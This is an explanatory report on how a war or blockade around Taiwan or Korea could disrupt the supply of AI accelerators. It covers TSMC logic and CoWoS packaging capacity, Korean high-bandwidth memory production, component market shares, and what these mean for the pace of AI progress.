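# The risk to AI chip supply from a Taiwan Strait or Korean conflict, and its effect on AI timelines

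## What an AI accelerator is made of, and where

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do the same work. Almost every advanced accelerator depends on factories in Taiwan, which make its calculating chips and join its parts together, and on factories in South Korea, which make much of its memory. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking the island by force, and North and South Korea have never signed a peace treaty.

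A war or blockade around Taiwan or Korea could cut off the world's supply of new accelerators. AI developers have relied on fast growth in computing power, so the loss could also delay AI progress. The length of the delay would depend on which step of production stops, how many chips are already in use, and how much of AI progress comes from computing power.

### From a design in California to a rack of servers

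Nvidia's Blackwell, launched in 2024, is an example of how an AI accelerator is made. It began as a design at the company's base in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no factories ("fabs") that make its chips. In the *Business* section of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia says this avoids much of the cost and risk of running factories and lets it concentrate on design, marketing and customer support. It therefore depends on suppliers for every stage of production after design. Nvidia says most of these suppliers are in Asia, though it is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

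The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. Blackwell's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches across, and each wafer is later cut into pieces called dies. The die that does the calculating is called the logic die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in its working notes, *Methodology*, that the kind of wafer used for accelerators sells for roughly $16,000 to $22,000 and yields dozens of usable dies.

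Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a process node, with a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into a given area. The number is a trade label and no longer measures any part of the transistor. Blackwell's node, for instance, is labelled 4-nanometre but belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometre family. The leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use that family or the newer 3-nanometre one.

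The machines that print the circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, and one Blackwell logic die roughly fills it. Nvidia puts two of these dies into each accelerator to get a bigger processor.

Some of these dies are now made in the United States. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2025 and has since begun volume production there. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, TSMC sends everything it makes in Arizona to Taiwan, roughly 7,000 miles away, for the steps that turn a die into a working accelerator.

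A logic die processes numbers far faster than ordinary computer memory can supply them, which is one reason it is of little use for AI on its own. AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and exchanges data with it over a very large number of parallel wires. The lowest chip in the stack, the base die, connects the memory above it to the logic die. Each Blackwell accelerator has eight stacks of a generation called HBM3e. Nvidia's three memory suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung, which make their HBM in South Korea, and Micron, an American company that makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. No HBM is made in the United States.

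Advanced packaging joins logic and memory closely enough for them to work as one device. Most leading accelerators use a TSMC method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. Machines first place the two logic dies and the eight memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. They then mount the interposer on a substrate, a small board that passes power and signals between the package and the server. The substrates come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. All of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, so the dies made in Arizona are shipped there for packaging. The American plants that could package them will not open before 2028.

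Packaging cannot start until the HBM has arrived, and a failure can ruin both the logic dies and the memory. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting a finished wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more, so an accelerator delivered today contains logic that left the fab about ten weeks ago. In January 2026 Nvidia held half-built products that had cost it $8.8 billion to make, and finished but unsold products that had cost about as much. A sudden stoppage in Taiwan would leave many accelerators unfinished.

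Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packaged accelerators into servers. They mount the accelerators on boards alongside ordinary processors, and put the boards into trays and the trays into racks. Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for this work. One Blackwell design links 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors in a single liquid-cooled system. For Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, Nvidia (2026) counts hundreds of suppliers with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and 150 of those suppliers are in Taiwan. Foxconn is building a plant in Houston and Wistron one in Fort Worth, but both will assemble systems around accelerators that arrive from Taiwan already packaged.

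Finally, the accelerators go to a data centre, where the owner adds networking, cooling and a power supply. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, reported about three months between delivery and paid use, but by late that year it had cut the wait to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A buyer cannot avoid this route by choosing a different designer. Google develops its TPUs with the American chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium accelerator with partners such as Marvell and Alchip, but both chips depend on TSMC's wafers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* adds that AMD's newer Helios system relies on Taiwanese packagers and server makers, and that OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first AI chip.

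### Counting computing power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of chips says little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the calculation:

H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

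These operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that leading developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of them per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent (H100e) an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ. The formula counts only arithmetic speed, so an accelerator with too little memory to keep its logic dies busy scores as high as an equally fast one with plenty. A shortage of HBM could therefore harm AI work more than a total in H100e would show, which matters particularly in a Korean conflict.

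The installed base, meaning all the accelerators already working in data centres, lags behind cumulative sales because chips take time to deliver and install. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and guesses that around 16 million of that was in operation.

### Why developers need new chips all the time

AI developers use accelerators to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. In experiments, which mostly come before training, researchers test methods at various scales, generate artificial training data and build models they never release. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training and experiments together make up a developer's research compute.

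Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, take up a small part of research compute budgets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, it estimates shares of 23% and 12%. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a developer short of chips could probably still do a large training run, but it would have to cut the experiments that researchers use to decide which run is worth doing.

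Serving users takes most of what remains. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent more on research compute that year ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion).

Both uses have grown at a pace that requires a steady supply of new chips. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year had arrived during it. A developer whose deliveries stopped would keep its existing chips but could not triple its stock again.

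It would also face a harder choice between serving customers and doing research, which can use the same machines. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Without new accelerators to support growth like that, a company has to turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from its researchers. New generations of accelerators also do more calculation per unit of electricity. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity and its computing power quadrupled.

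OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so in a shortage the leading developers could keep growing for a time by outbidding other users.

Epoch AI calls the growth of computing power "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress", but it does not expect progress to stall if that growth slows. It argues that steady spending would still enlarge the stock of computing power for years, that chips would keep improving, and that researchers can train new models on a fixed number of machines. Only the last point would still hold if chip production in Taiwan stopped completely, because there would be no chips for sale.

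Chip supply affects AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing everything that a human AI researcher can do. Forecasters usually assume, openly or not, that computing power will keep growing. If it stops growing, the forecast date moves later. The length of the delay depends partly on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that get the same result from less computing, and on whether researchers can keep finding such improvements without more chips to test them on.

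### The two disputes

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people. Its government ruled mainland China until 1949, when it lost a civil war and retreated to the island, and the victorious Communists founded the People's Republic. China's leader, Xi Jinping, speaks of "peaceful reunification" but has said that China "will never promise to renounce the use of force". The United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, it provides Taiwan with arms, but the act does not specify whether American forces would defend the island, a position known as strategic ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) reports anxiety on the island after President Trump said, during a May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package, which he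 called "a very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that American policy had not changed.

The Korean War began when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. An armistice ended the fighting in 1953, but no peace treaty followed. A 1953 treaty explicitly commits the United States to defend South Korea, and about 28,500 American troops are stationed there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *South Korea* (2026). North Korea has nuclear weapons and has refused almost all substantive contact with Washington and Seoul since 2019. In August 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called for talks on a "peace regime" to replace the armistice, as Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution*. In November the North published a revised constitution that treats the South as a separate country and drops the goal of reunification. It does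 not call the South an enemy or define the exact border, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*.

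## Logic chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan

AI companies could cope with a shortage of logic dies more easily than a shortage of advanced packaging. Accelerators use only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic output, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for more of it. They already take most of the advanced packaging capacity, which leaves them few other customers to outbid.

### How CoWoS works

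CoWoS starts with parts that have already passed tests. TSMC tests the logic dies before cutting up the wafer because many are faulty. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies work at advanced nodes, and larger dies fail more often. The memory stacks arrive complete from their makers.

TSMC prepares the interposers separately. In CoWoS-S, the original version of the method, the interposer is a piece of silicon with vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias, running down into it. One wafer holds many interposers, and TSMC leaves the wafer whole for the next step.

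WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* gives the following order for the packaging steps. In the "chip-on-wafer" step, machines bond the logic dies and memory stacks to the interposer wafer through tiny metal contacts called micro-bumps. The machines then thin the wafer until the ends of the vias show through, add larger solder bumps, and cut the wafer into separate modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, and the finished package is tested again.

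Those tests now take longer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times longer to test than Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and Rubin could take up to seven times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Each accelerator occupies the test equipment for longer, so the same plant finishes fewer of them.

Accelerators have also outgrown the silicon interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS®* gives the interposer's maximum size as about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. For larger sizes, TSMC recommends one of two newer versions of CoWoS. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, has similar layers but embeds small pieces of silicon where chips need especially dense connections.

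TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions of nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of its October 2026 earnings call. Packaging capacity is counted in wafers, and fewer large packages fit on each wafer. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for at most 26 interposers of 2,700 square millimetres but only 17 of the five-times size, and fewer fit in practice because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a disc. As packages grow, the number of accelerators therefore rises more slowly than the number of wafers, though each accelerator delivers more computing power.

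Faults cost far more at the packaging stage than before it. If TSMC finds a bad logic die on the wafer, it loses only that die, but a failed package also wastes good dies and good memory. Heat is one cause of failure, because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts, which strains the bumps between them. Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S yields (the share of packages that work) at 95% to 99%. CoWoS-L yields were lower at first, until a change to a mask (the stencil that carries a circuit pattern) fixed the problem in late 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that CoWoS yields had passed 98% by May 2026.

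To get 1,000 working Blackwells at a 98% packaging yield, TSMC has to start about 1,020 and loses about 40 logic dies and 160 memory stacks. At 95%, it has to start about 1,053 and loses about 106 dies and 424 stacks. A new packaging plant with inexperienced staff would have a lower yield, so it would waste memory as well as time.

### How much of the capacity is in Taiwan

TSMC's share of chipmaking depends on the definition. TrendForce estimates that TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC's 2025 annual report gives its share as 40%, using a wider definition that adds packaging, testing and companies that manufacture their own designs. Both figures include older and simpler chips, so neither describes AI accelerators well. Epoch AI estimates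 that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity for processes of 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%.

Most of that capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC's four largest 12-inch fabs are there, and its only others at the end of 2025 were single plants in China, Japan and Arizona. Of those three, only the Arizona plant makes chips advanced enough for the leading accelerators, using a 4-nanometre process. TSMC makes all its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and will until a second Arizona plant starts 3-nanometre production, which it expects in the third quarter of 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, 3-nanometre chips brought in 33% of its sales, 2-nanometre chips 8% and the 5-nanometre family 28%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

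Capacity is also concentrated within the island. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) places much of the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre production at one site, Fab 18 in the southern city of Tainan. The 2-nanometre lines are in Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the far south.

Packaging is even more concentrated. TSMC runs eleven advanced packaging plants, all in Taiwan, at six locations from Taoyuan in the north to Tainan in the south. Not all of them do CoWoS. One Tainan plant, a converted display factory, should reach more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, or roughly a third of the company's total.

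TSMC does not publish its total CoWoS capacity, but analysts and the trade press estimate it. Epoch AI's sources suggest 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For 2026, Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of over 106,000, and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of the year. Reports for 2027 range from at least 200,000 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*) to 227,000. TecnoAndroid expects 260,000 by the end of 2028. These figures all come from unnamed industry sources, but they are consistent enough to show capacity roughly doubling within two years. Nearly all of the growth before 2028 will be in Taiwan.

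The research arm of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the world's roughly 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Rivals such as Intel will package some of the rest.

### How much of each component AI uses

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's advanced logic, CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory goes into accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It first estimates how many accelerators each company sold, mostly from financial reports, and adds those that were unfinished or unsold. It then works out the components that each type needs. For logic wafers the calculation is:

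wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

For an accelerator with two logic dies, like Blackwell, the first term counts pairs of dies. Finally, Epoch AI calculates the components used as a share of its estimate of world supply. TSMC reports its revenue from each node, so Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing that revenue by an assumed price per wafer and then scaling up for TSMC's share of the market. It measures memory in dollars to match the published market-size estimates it uses.

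The detailed version of this model gives the following results for 2025.

| Component | Used by the four designers | Used by Nvidia alone | Four designers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | 10% of world supply | 7% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 59% | $8.3 billion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 69% | $31.5 billion |

A simpler calculation by Epoch AI put CoWoS and memory both above 90% and logic at about 12%. Its logic figure differs from the detailed calculation's partly because it assumes that logic leaves the fab 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, rather than 10. Supply was growing, so an earlier period contains fewer wafers, and the same accelerators account for a larger share of them.

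Epoch AI's estimates rest on assumed prices, yields and product mixes, and they leave out accelerators designed by Meta, Microsoft and others. They agree with outside figures on the main points. Its estimate of AMD's CoWoS use, 55,000 wafers, is close to JP Morgan's 52,000, though JP Morgan's figure for Google's chips is about a fifth higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 4% to 12% fewer 3-nanometre wafers than Epoch AI does, which would make AI's share of logic slightly larger. These corrections are all small compared with the gap between AI's share of logic, a tenth, and its share of CoWoS, nine-tenths.

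### What a shortage could take from phones

Most advanced logic production that does not go to accelerators goes to phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers together. The same machines can print either kind of chip, so in a shortage TSMC could start accelerator wafers in place of phone wafers, using masks it already has. TSMC can also move capacity between nodes. It is already converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production, which reuses 85% to 90% of the tools.

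At 2025 rates, losing half of the world's advanced logic capacity would still leave five times what the four designers used. Losing half of all CoWoS capacity would leave enough for only about 57% of their accelerators, even if the designers got all of it.

TSMC cannot turn a half-finished phone wafer into accelerators, so diverting capacity from phone chips would yield extra dies only after a full production cycle, and packaging would add about two more months. Phone makers also have contracts and would bid for the same capacity. The most important limit is that the fabs that could switch are also in Taiwan. Switching would help if an earthquake, a power shortage or a partial shipping stoppage reduced output, but not if production stopped across the whole island.

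The reserve of capacity that could be diverted to AI chips is also shrinking. TSMC expects wafer shipments for AI accelerators to be eleven times higher in 2026 than in 2022. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators but also ordinary servers, personal computers and games consoles, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphones fell from 29% to 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Phones still brought in about $9.8 billion that quarter across all nodes, more than the four designers spent on logic in all of 2025. Diverting capacity would still help a good deal in 2027, though less than the 2025 shares suggest.

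### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the first component to run short. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines quickly, and the designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed near that level.

High-bandwidth memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers' share of the world's supply rose from 64% in late 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% by the end of that year. Newer accelerators each carried far more memory, and American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, which left more for the four. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic chips to become a more serious constraint as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin moved to 3 nanometres.

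Logic supply has since tightened as predicted. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines were already running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. But packaging has tightened again too. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%. Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, estimated that CoWoS output was about 30% short of demand, according to a news report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*.

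Because all three components are scarce at once, the industry has no idle production lines to help it catch up after a stoppage. If Taiwan's packaging plants closed for a month and reopened undamaged, TSMC could not run them much harder than before, so most of that month's accelerators, and everything queued behind them, would arrive about a month late.

### Why the capacity is hard to move

Packaging equipment takes longer to get than buildings, as the converted display factory in Tainan shows. Chen reports waits of at least seven to nine months for the equipment, and Tom's Hardware reports that typical waits used to be three to six months and are now as long as eight. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. After a disaster in Taiwan, a company trying to build elsewhere would have to wait in the same queue as other buyers.

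TSMC needs well over a year to add a fab even in Taiwan, where its suppliers are nearby. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which it expects to reach mass production in the first half of 2028.

Engineers in Taiwan hold much of the necessary knowledge. TSMC brings new processes into production near its research centre in Hsinchu, where researchers and production engineers work out faults together, and then transfers the results to other sites. It has made these transfers easier by standardising recipes, tool settings and control systems across its plants, and says it moved its 2-nanometre process between fabs 20% faster than its 3-nanometre one. Common settings also reduce requalification, the testing that customers do before they accept chips from a different plant. These measures help TSMC spread production among its own sites, but a designer that switched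 to another foundry would have to adapt its design to a different process and qualify the result from the beginning.

Advanced packaging also depends on Taiwan through TSMC's suppliers. CoWoS needs substrates, test services, chemicals and specialist tools, and the companies that provide them have to adjust their products together whenever the package changes. A guide to Taiwan's packaging industry by penchan lists ASE for packaging, Unimicron for substrates and KYEC for testing. Customers who cannot get CoWoS capacity often turn to other companies in Taiwan. Of the three firms TecnoAndroid lists as gaining from the shortage, ASE and UMC are Taiwanese and Amkor is American. DIGITIMES expects ASE to have 45,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-like capacity by the end of 2027, against 20,000 for Amkor.

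TSMC's plans will keep most of the industry in Taiwan. Wei said in October that the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad.

Server assembly is easier to move than packaging because it consists mainly of fitting finished parts together, but the Texas plants of Foxconn and Wistron will still need accelerators from Taiwan. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, according to the October 2026 import estimates summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most accelerators therefore have to leave Taiwan by air or sea after packaging, so closing its airports and ports would hold back finished chips even if every factory kept working.

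## High-bandwidth memory in South Korea

TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan cannot finish an accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, earn about five-sixths of the world's HBM revenue. Their production lines already run continuously. Other companies could not quickly replace the output of a lost Korean plant, because HBM requires more equipment and skill to make than other memory.

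### How makers build a stack

HBM is made from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Makers print the DRAM circuits on a wafer much as they would for a laptop, then add several steps. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes these steps. Makers etch fine vertical holes into the silicon and fill them with metal to form through-silicon vias. They then fix the wafer to a temporary carrier, grind it down until the vias show, and add bumps to both faces so that each die can connect to the ones above and below it. The top die needs no vias and has bumps on only one face, and makers leave it thicker so that it survives handling.

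Machines then stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machines must place each die to within a few micrometres. They must also press evenly, because a slight warp gets worse with every layer. SK hynix heats the whole stack once to form all the joints, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and join each layer separately with heat and pressure. SK hynix's method is faster, and its moulding compound carries away more heat, which helps because DRAM tolerates heat badly.

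Each joint is another chance of failure. If 99% of joints succeed, the share of good stacks is:

share of good stacks = 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of DRAM dies

If each die were stacked with a 99% yield, 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks would work. Real yields fall faster because small tilts that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one. Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more at the wafer stage, partly because the vias have to carry enough power to the top of the stack. For HBM3e, SK hynix rearranged its power connections and used almost six times as many vias. Each maker keeps its via layout secret, so a rival could not simply copy it after a disaster.

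The packaging plant also tests the memory before shipping it. HBM faults are already the most common cause of accelerator failures in data centres.

HBM production can also stop without damage to any factory. The South Korean company Hanmi had a near-monopoly on the machines that bond the dies, and was SK hynix's only supplier until SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor in late 2024. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, perhaps weeks, and that Samsung and Micron could not have filled the gap quickly. A small order from SK hynix was enough to restore the service.

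### Why accelerators stall without it

Processor speed has grown much faster than memory speed, a problem that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. As a result, AI chips often sit idle waiting for data, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait with a connection 16 times wider than an ordinary memory channel, according to *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair. Each HBM3e stack has more than a thousand wires to the logic die.

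Memory limits an accelerator most when a model is answering users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads the model's parameters and stored data about the conversation from HBM, then does relatively little arithmetic on them. Blackwell can hold 192 gigabytes in HBM and read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so reading everything once takes 0.024 seconds. A model that needed all of that data for every token could write at most about 42 tokens a second in one conversation, even with faster logic dies. Operators get more from each read by serving many conversations together, but each conversation takes up memory.

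If Blackwell had six memory stacks instead of eight, its memory bandwidth would fall by a quarter, and so would its output on tasks limited by that bandwidth. Its rating in H100-equivalents would not change.

A memory shortage would slow pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, less than inference, because pre-training does more arithmetic for each byte read. But developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Producing those attempts is inference, so a shortage would slow research as well as service to customers. Operators can move some conversation data to ordinary DRAM or storage drives, but SK hynix and Samsung are also the two largest makers of ordinary DRAM.

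### Market shares by revenue and volume

Most published market shares measure revenue. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q1 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| SK hynix and Samsung together | 79% | 79% | 83% | 63% |

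The HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 total 101% because of rounding. Gray, an analyst at a Washington think tank, gives the same combined Korean shares, 83% of HBM and 63% of DRAM.

The Korean share is slightly higher in the latest DRAM figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint's estimates for that quarter, reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), are within half a percentage point of these.

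Figures for HBM market share by volume are rarer than figures by revenue. SK hynix cites a Counterpoint estimate that it made 62% of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025, close to its 64% share of revenue. AI Frontiers reports that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron together control 97% of HBM wafer production.

Price changes can shift revenue shares even when output stays the same. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, although its revenue more than tripled. According to Counterpoint's Hwang Min-seong in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), one reason is that ordinary DRAM became much more expensive while HBM became cheaper, which hurt SK hynix, the largest seller of HBM.

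Hwang expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027 because customers have responded well to HBM4, its newest generation, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). That would help buyers who worry about relying on one company, but both companies make their HBM in South Korea.

### Where the Korean plants are

HBM is made in "a handful of facilities in East Asia" (Freed, Pilz et al., *High Bandwidth Memory*, RAND primer, 2026). Most of the Korean facilities are in or just south of Gyeonggi, the province that surrounds Seoul.

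SK hynix has its headquarters and three fabs at Icheon in Gyeonggi. The newest, M16, dates from 2021 and mainly makes DRAM, according to SK hynix. The company's other manufacturing centre is Cheongju, farther south. The older fabs there make flash memory, but SK hynix is turning a newer one, M15X, into a DRAM plant for HBM. It already has a packaging and testing plant in Cheongju and is building another for 19 trillion won (about $12.9 billion), according to All About Industries' *SK Hynix Invests 12 Billion USD in New Packaging Plant*. SK hynix also plans four fabs at Yongin in Gyeonggi, and has moved the opening of the first clean room there from May 2027 to February 2027.

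Samsung's main chip complexes are in Yongin, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, all in Gyeonggi (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju*). According to Financial News (2026), Samsung is expanding HBM production at Pyeongtaek, and Cheonan, to the south, is a major centre for later production stages, including stacking. Samsung is also investing in HBM at Onyang, near Cheonan. A long closure at Cheonan could therefore delay finished memory even if Pyeongtaek kept making wafers.

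In June 2026 the South Korean government announced a second chipmaking region in the south-west, where Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory fabs. The region would spread the industry beyond the area around Seoul, but Gray doesn't expect the companies' new plants to start operating until 2030.

### Memory's share of the cost

Memory's share of spending on accelerator components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose figures cover the same four designers as its estimates of component use. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at about 13% to 14%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

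Allowing only for uncertainty about HBM prices, memory's estimated share of component costs was 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% in late 2025, so the rise looks real. The two ranges would overlap only if Epoch AI had misjudged the cost of memory and the cost of every other component in opposite directions.

The share rose partly because each new accelerator carries more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, Blackwell has 192, and Nvidia plans 1,024 for Rubin Ultra. Patel and colleagues argue that developers soon use any extra memory by building larger models and letting them handle longer conversations. If they are right, dependence on Korean memory will grow faster than the number of accelerators. The cost share in 2026 is harder to estimate, because HBM prices fell early in the year and have since begun to rise.

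### Why memory is short

Howell (2026) argues in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a study for the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, that AI demand for HBM is creating memory shortages across industries. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that the shortage spreads to other products because the same production lines make both HBM and ordinary DRAM. When a manufacturer switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gets far less memory from them.

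HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026). The vias take up part of this extra area. According to Patel and colleagues, an SK hynix DDR4 chip, a type of conventional DRAM, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM3 therefore needs about 1.85 times as much silicon per bit before any losses. Dies lost in stacking and testing probably explain much of the remaining gap.

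If a maker switches 30 of every 100 DRAM wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 30%. The 30 HBM wafers hold only as much memory as 10 ordinary ones, so its total output in bits falls by 20%.

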